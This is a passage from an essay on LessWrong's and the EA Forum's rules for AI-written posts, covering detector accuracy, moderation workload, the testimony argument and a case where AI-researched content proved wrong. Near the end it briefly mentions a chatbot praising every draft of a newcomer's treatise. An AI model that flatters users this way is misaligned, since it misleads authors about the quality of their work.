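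The same study found that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after an LLM had lightly edited them. It flagged 80% of the lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. LessWrong allows light editing by an LLM without a label, so an author could follow the rule and still get an automatic rejection. How often this happens depends on the threshold and on how the study's light edits compare with the few scattered changes that LessWrong counts as light editing.

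Lowering the threshold for labeling a text AI-written makes false positives more likely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on university applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram labeled very few of them "AI", but counting "mixed" labels as AI use made the false-positive rate much higher.

Nick Laing, a regular on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, had his first LessWrong comment rejected as LLM-written. The comment was about an observational study of melatonin, and he said he never uses LLMs to write or even edit comments. When he reread it, he was a bit horrified to find the first sentence bland enough to pass for AI. He didn't know whether software or a moderator had made the decision, so this reported false positive can't confidently be blamed on Pangram.

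Critics of automatic rejection often rely on results from other detectors. One cited a 2025 study in which GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, gave human-written essays of 350 to 800 words an average 14.75% chance of being AI-written. This average doesn't show how many essays would be wrongly flagged. If most essays score a little above zero and a few score high, the average can be 14.75% even though a strict threshold flags hardly any. A newcomer reported that QuillBot and GPTZero, neither of which LessWrong uses, had flagged three papers written without AI.

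Results for GPTZero don't carry over to Pangram. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. They disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. The comparison doesn't show which was right. The best argument for LessWrong's choice of Pangram comes from an evaluation by Jabarian and Imas (2025). *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

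### How many rejections moderators make by hand

Shortly before the March 2026 change, a critic searched the moderation log for "LLM Writing" and found about 12 manual rejections on that ground in six months. LessWrong had accepted 507 posts in February alone. The critic concluded that manual rejections for AI writing were less than 1% of posts, and that the site had room to be more welcoming.

Twelve rejections in six months is two a month, or about 0.4% of February's accepted posts. But the count leaves out automatic rejections, which the critic acknowledged were the vast majority. Searching for one phrase could also miss posts that moderators rejected under another heading, such as "Not obviously not Language Model". The count therefore measures how rarely a person had to decide once software was making most of the decisions. It doesn't show how much AI writing would reach readers without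 the filter, given that a moderator in the NATO discussion had linked to 12 obviously AI-written submissions from the previous 12 hours.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum's moderators (2026) use the same detector, Pangram, but leave the posts up. They first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures. Others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The moderators had been checking doubtful cases with Pangram and found it "remarkably accurate", so on 3 July 2026 they switched to labelling posts with Pangram.

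LessWrong now labels a post "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unlabelled, depending on which band its Pangram score falls in. The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on Pangram's exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can save a draft to see which label it will get, and dispute the result by email or by reporting their own post.

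A wrong verdict leads the EA Forum to put a misleading label on a post and LessWrong to keep the post off the site. The EA Forum's system is milder but leaves more work to readers. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, an EA Forum user complained that just reading the day's titles was tiring, because so many belonged to long, complicated posts by new users with no apparent human thought behind them. They wanted the Forum to delete posts that Pangram had already flagged, or at least to show the label in the list of all posts so that readers could skip them without opening them.

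## The reasons for the policy and the objections to them

### Why the moderators do not leave it to votes

Many critics wanted LessWrong's moderators to leave AI-written posts up and rely on karma to make the bad ones less visible. One commenter on the March 2025 policy said they would want an entirely AI-generated post on the site if it passed every quality check, with the model credited as the author. A critic of the 2026 revision also thought that upvotes should determine what kind of writing people see.

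Raymond Arnold's answer on LessWrong focused on how much moderation a small team can sustain. LLMs let many people submit text without checking whether it is true or relevant. He thought some of this text was about as good as the bottom quarter of what the site already publishes. The moderators let that quarter in, though it is below the standard they want, because checking it properly would take too much work, and they rely on automatic rate limits to contain it. Those limits couldn't contain a flood of AI text. Arnold guessed that AI text would have to match the top half of LessWrong's users, and maybe the top quarter, before it did the site more good than harm.

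Another reply to the commenter is that readers can get LLM text whenever they like, with a prompt suited to their own question, while human writing is comparatively scarce. This reply would apply even if AI posts were as good as human ones.

There is some evidence that voting sometimes fails to filter out AI text. In March 2023, one user posted an LLM-written critique on LessWrong as an experiment, and it got some upvotes. Another user saw a vapid post, blatantly written by GPT-4o, spend several hours on the front page of the technology forum Hacker News with about 70 upvotes. Arnold has seen obvious slop reach about 20 karma on LessWrong. These anecdotes don't show how often voters are fooled.

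One moderator thought that without the filter, readers would rightly downvote the rejected posts heavily, but the site would lose a lot of readers in the process. This is a better argument against relying on votes, because someone has to read a bad post before voting it down. The EA Forum's moderators describe the same problem. They have seen many posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, surrounded by repetition. They still chose to leave the decision to readers.

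In the NATO discussion, a moderator estimated that skimming and rejecting AI-written posts took 5 to 15 minutes a day. The burden is small only because the moderators reject these posts quickly. Working out which of a dozen long essays contained a good idea would take hours every day.

### Second-language and disabled writers

The moderators' refusal to make exceptions is hardest on people who struggle to write English prose. One commenter, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL (an English test marked out of 120), used LLMs to check grammar and technical terms. The commenter supplied the ideas and experiences but couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look like AI. They argued that a policy with no room for such writers uses language as a filter that blocks good ideas from other cultures.

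A moderator agreed that non-native speakers may have gained something from LLMs that native speakers hadn't, and was sad to take it away. But the moderator argued that the policy at worst returned everyone to the situation before LLMs, and that an exemption would bring back the work of judging each case without making the prose read any better. Another non-native speaker objected to the first one speaking for the whole group. This commenter suggested risking a few grammatical errors or asking a person to read the draft, and was much less wary of using AI in their native language than in English, presumably because a writer can more easily notice a change of meaning in a language they know well.

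The 2026 definition helps the first commenter, since light editing by an LLM no longer needs a label, though Pangram may still flag the result. Translation is a harder case, because some people write a post in their own language and have an LLM put it into English, so the model writes every English sentence. One commenter who would welcome a total ban on LLM-assisted writing was inclined to exempt straightforward translation and transcription. The moderators accept lightly edited dictation, but their definition doesn't mention translation.

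A disabled writer who depends on an LLM for prose, as James Miller does, can publish that prose inside a block. This helps less if readers skip the blocks, and some have said they do.

### The argument from testimony

The cost of checking explains why moderators reject so much from newcomers. It doesn't explain why an established author with a good post should have to label the AI-written parts. For that, the moderators drew on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. Testimony here means a statement that a person stands behind, answers questions about and stakes a reputation on. TsviBT's argument has four steps:

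1. When people share words, they care mainly about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore can't do the job that human text does in communication.
4. So people shouldn't share LLM text as if someone had written it, and readers shouldn't read it that way.

The first step is based on the difficulty of checking what other people say. Listeners therefore keep track of who has been right about what, and they trace claims back to their origin. In one of TsviBT's examples, David decides that a group should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David needs to know that he has only one witness. TsviBT complains that LLM text consists of unsourced summaries of what people roughly agree on, with no witness to question.

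TsviBT also asks what an author gains by publishing AI-written text. If the text makes a surprising claim that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know whether it is true. An author who has investigated the claim could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it, and TsviBT would rather read the prompt. One commenter replied that the prompt is often not enough, because a long exchange with a model has too much context for anyone else to reproduce the result.

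Commenters objected most to the second step. One pointed out that when GPT-5 is given a hard scientific task, it writes code, looks things up and corrects itself, which looks a lot like thinking. TsviBT had no strong reason to doubt that LLMs have whatever mental states are needed to handle grammar or know the capital of Iraq, but thought they lacked the deeper processes that create new concepts, which novel science especially needs.

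The claim that AI models produce no original work was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now, because AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics during 2026. This makes it hard to argue that models lack minds because they produce no original work, though it doesn't prove that they have minds.

The argument does not need its second step. TsviBT added that even if LLMs are genuine minds, the text they generate is still not the *user's* testimony. The moderators relied on this version in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, writing that it is "merely sufficient that someone else produced the text". They compared unlabelled AI text to plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. A commenter on TsviBT's essay made nearly the same point about ghostwriters, who never became a problem for forums because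 they cost much more than an LLM.

One user worried that the rule would turn into a ban on all LLM output. This user argued that Claude is in some sense testifying about what it perceives when it recites its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation). A moderator answered that the policy concerns only whether LLM text is the testimony of the human who publishes it, not whether it can be testimony at all. This makes the rule much less likely to become outdated as AI improves, because even a better model's text isn't a statement of its user's beliefs.

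### Claims that readers can check for themselves

For some texts, it hardly matters what the writer was thinking. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two LessWrong posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The other is a set of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If both turned out to be LLM output, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless. Another critic made a similar case for machine-checked proofs and for forecasts from a model with a better record than human experts, but still wanted to know what the model had contributed.

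TsviBT largely agreed with the second critic, but replied that the list left out much of what people write, such as personal stories and hard-to-verify claims on which someone stakes their reputation.

Most LessWrong posts fall between the Collatz example and the veterans' stories. In a post about Christian homeschoolers, written with an LLM's help, Buck says he spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager and found it great. The commenter who gave the Collatz example said this line was closer to the veterans' stories. Buck then published his pre-LLM draft, which contained the line word for word. The testimony was honest, but readers could confirm this only by seeing a draft of a kind that authors rarely publish.

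The rules partly reflect this distinction. Code needs no label, which presumably covers a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An LLM's English explanation of the proof must be labeled.

The testimony argument only supports labelling, because a reader who sees Claude's name on a block isn't misled about whose words they are. The moderators' reluctance to approve a newcomer's post made up of such blocks therefore has to be based on the effort of checking the text or on its quality.

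### Good prose as a sign of effort

Arnold posted what he called a somewhat dissenting opinion under the March 2026 announcement. He was more worried than his colleagues about LLM text corroding the site's culture, and he did not see false first-person statements as the main problem. An author who publishes something implicitly vouches that each statement is interesting and a worthwhile part of a broader conversation, whether or not it is the author's own opinion. Unlike the testimony argument, this covers an author who sincerely believes every sentence of an LLM's essay but has never asked whether each one deserves a reader's time.

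Arnold thought that over 75% of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake if they gave LLMs a significant part in their writing. He would trust people to do this if they had written several posts with 100 karma or more, or obviously could, but he still worried slightly about long-term damage to their reasoning. TsviBT, who had a similar concern, said that writing usually gives the writer new thoughts, and compared having an LLM do it to generating a video of the writer's AI lookalike exercising.

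Readers also lose a way to judge posts. One commenter called writing a "proof-of-work", meaning that it shows the author made an effort, and thought LLMs had greatly reduced the effort needed, if not eliminated it. Another told a critic of the policy that if everyone's prose improves but their thinking doesn't, good prose no longer helps readers find good ideas. This commenter admitted that good prose had always been a weak signal, since some good thinkers write badly. The critic became more sympathetic, but thought LessWrong should measure effort directly, by tracking how long authors spend on a draft and how often they edit it. Authors could easily fake this activity, because the new editor lets AI agents edit drafts.

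Defenders of AI-assisted writing often cite Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who has credited Claude with writing some of his posts. In 2025, one commenter considered two of them, about the psychology of LLMs and about letting AI assistants contact their developers, a success for the method. The commenter thought it plausible that Kulveit had edited very little because he had contributed so much in conversation with Claude. A year later, another reader said that Kulveit's co-written posts had nearly always been very valuable, even though some sentences sounded LLM-written, and that it would be unfair to put the posts in a box that people ignore.

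The blocks also poorly suit this kind of "cyborg" writing, in which a person passes a text back and forth with a model, because the result seldom divides into human parts and AI parts. A moderator agreed that the blocks don't fit such cases neatly and said the team was considering ways to show more detail, but worried about making the system too complicated to understand.

One regular, however, had been unimpressed by all the LLM-assisted writing they had seen, including cyborg writing by established users. If Kulveit's posts are as good as his admirers think, they show that AI-assisted prose can be worth reading. Arnold doesn't deny this, since he accepts heavy LLM editing in a process that begins and ends with a lot of human involvement. Kulveit's readers also know his earlier work, so they have a reason to read past an LLM-sounding sentence in his posts but not in a stranger's.

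### AI research behind human prose

The rules cover wording, so an author doesn't have to mark AI research if a human writes it up. One commenter was far more concerned about AI-researched facts than about AI-written sentences, and proposed flagging facts from an LLM that nobody had independently verified. Another replied that relying on such facts was ordinary bad research, no different from careless use of Google.

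Croissanthology's *Solar Storms* (2026) was a test case in the dispute. The post describes how a solar eruption could damage the large transformers that electricity grids depend on. Changing magnetic fields drive currents through the ground and into long power lines. These currents magnetize a transformer's iron core beyond what it can handle, and the transformer overheats and may explode. Replacing one takes years. Croissanthology recommended a device that blocks the currents and costs about $500,000 per transformer.

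Croissanthology knew almost nothing about the post's subject beforehand and credited Claude Opus 4.6 with much of the research. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, meaning they chose it as one of the site's best and emailed it to subscribers.

Commenters then found errors. Jeffrey Heninger, who has worked on fusion plasma physics, showed that an AI-generated diagram put electrical currents in the wrong parts of the atmosphere. He also sent the post to Jason Derr, a space plasma physicist. Derr didn't comment himself, but Heninger reported that Derr found the plasma physics "mostly wrong". For example, the post treated the direction of an eruption's magnetic field as a 50-50 chance, although scientists can predict a good deal about it. Heninger agreed with the broad point that solar activity can have major effects on the grid.

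Gwern thought that errors in the most easily checked parts of the post discredited the rest, and that correcting them one by one didn't fix the process that had produced them. A defender of the post answered that almost none of the text was LLM-written, and that relying on an LLM for facts was no different in kind from relying on *New York Times* articles. Another commenter disagreed, because a newspaper has fact-checking standards, a reputation to protect and reporters it can fire for making things up. That reply is much the same as TsviBT's argument, applied to sources.

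The moderator who had curated the post said that the optimal number of mistaken curations is probably not zero, but planned to think harder about which subjects have errors that are difficult to verify. In the comments on the March 2026 announcement, a moderator at first said that people had "psyched themselves out" into believing the post was full of major errors. After reading Heninger's report, this moderator tentatively accepted that the post had more errors than they would have wanted, and was no longer sure about the curation. They still thought the core thesis was fine and that most complaints about LLM research missed the point.

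The critics are right that the labelling rule would not have caught Croissanthology's post, because text written by a human needs no block. Under the 2025 policy, authors using AI for writing assistance were supposed to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. The 2026 definition has no equivalent. But a label for AI research probably would not have helped much, since Croissanthology had disclosed the AI research at the end of the post and the moderators curated it anyway. Several AI fact-checkers had also reviewed the post. Croissanthology doubted that using Google would have led to fewer errors, but regretted not asking an expert before publishing.

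### Whether labels hold back automated research

Early in 2026, a critic argued that labels would drive away people who try to get AI systems to do alignment research with little human help. These people would have to produce good work and then persuade readers to look at it despite the label, and those who are best at producing the work may not be good at persuading readers. Academics were already reporting that coding agents could produce social science papers. The critic asked why anyone would spend months guiding an agent through alignment research if the result was treated the same as naive LLM posts. They suggested letting authors spend karma to have their work treated separately.

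A moderator replied that LessWrong doesn't restrict the use of LLMs in research, and that LLMs had probably done much of the work behind a recent empirical post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The moderator thought that current models couldn't fully automate alignment research, and certainly not so cheaply that the main expense would be an expert's time to check the result and write it up. If that changed, the moderator said, the site would have to rethink a great deal. The moderator thought there was an over 80% chance that such work would come from AI companies first, and so wasn't very worried about putting off outsiders.

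The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the first part of this reply. Models that settle decades-old problems can clearly do original work. Alignment research is a different field but a related one, so a policy can't depend for long on the assumption that models can't do original work there.

The critic also disputed the prediction about AI companies, because the people reporting automated papers were academics. Even if the companies come first, outsiders can do useful work with the models the companies release, so it still matters whether a label discourages them.

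Moderators, however, have less reason to care about what the best models can do than about how often a stranger's AI-written submission is sound. When a company announces a major proof, its own experts can check the argument and a computer can verify a formal version. A newcomer's treatise on alignment has usually had neither check, and its author may have spent months with a chatbot that praised every draft.

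Nobody has measured what share of AI-written submissions is sound. If one in a hundred were sound and each submission took an hour to assess, moderators would spend a hundred hours for every sound post they found. Better models may raise the share, but they also make it easier to submit more. A machine-checked proof takes moderators much less time, because a computer can verify it and they only have to confirm that it proves what the author says it does. Most arguments about AI alignment can't yet be written as such proofs, so someone still has to read them.
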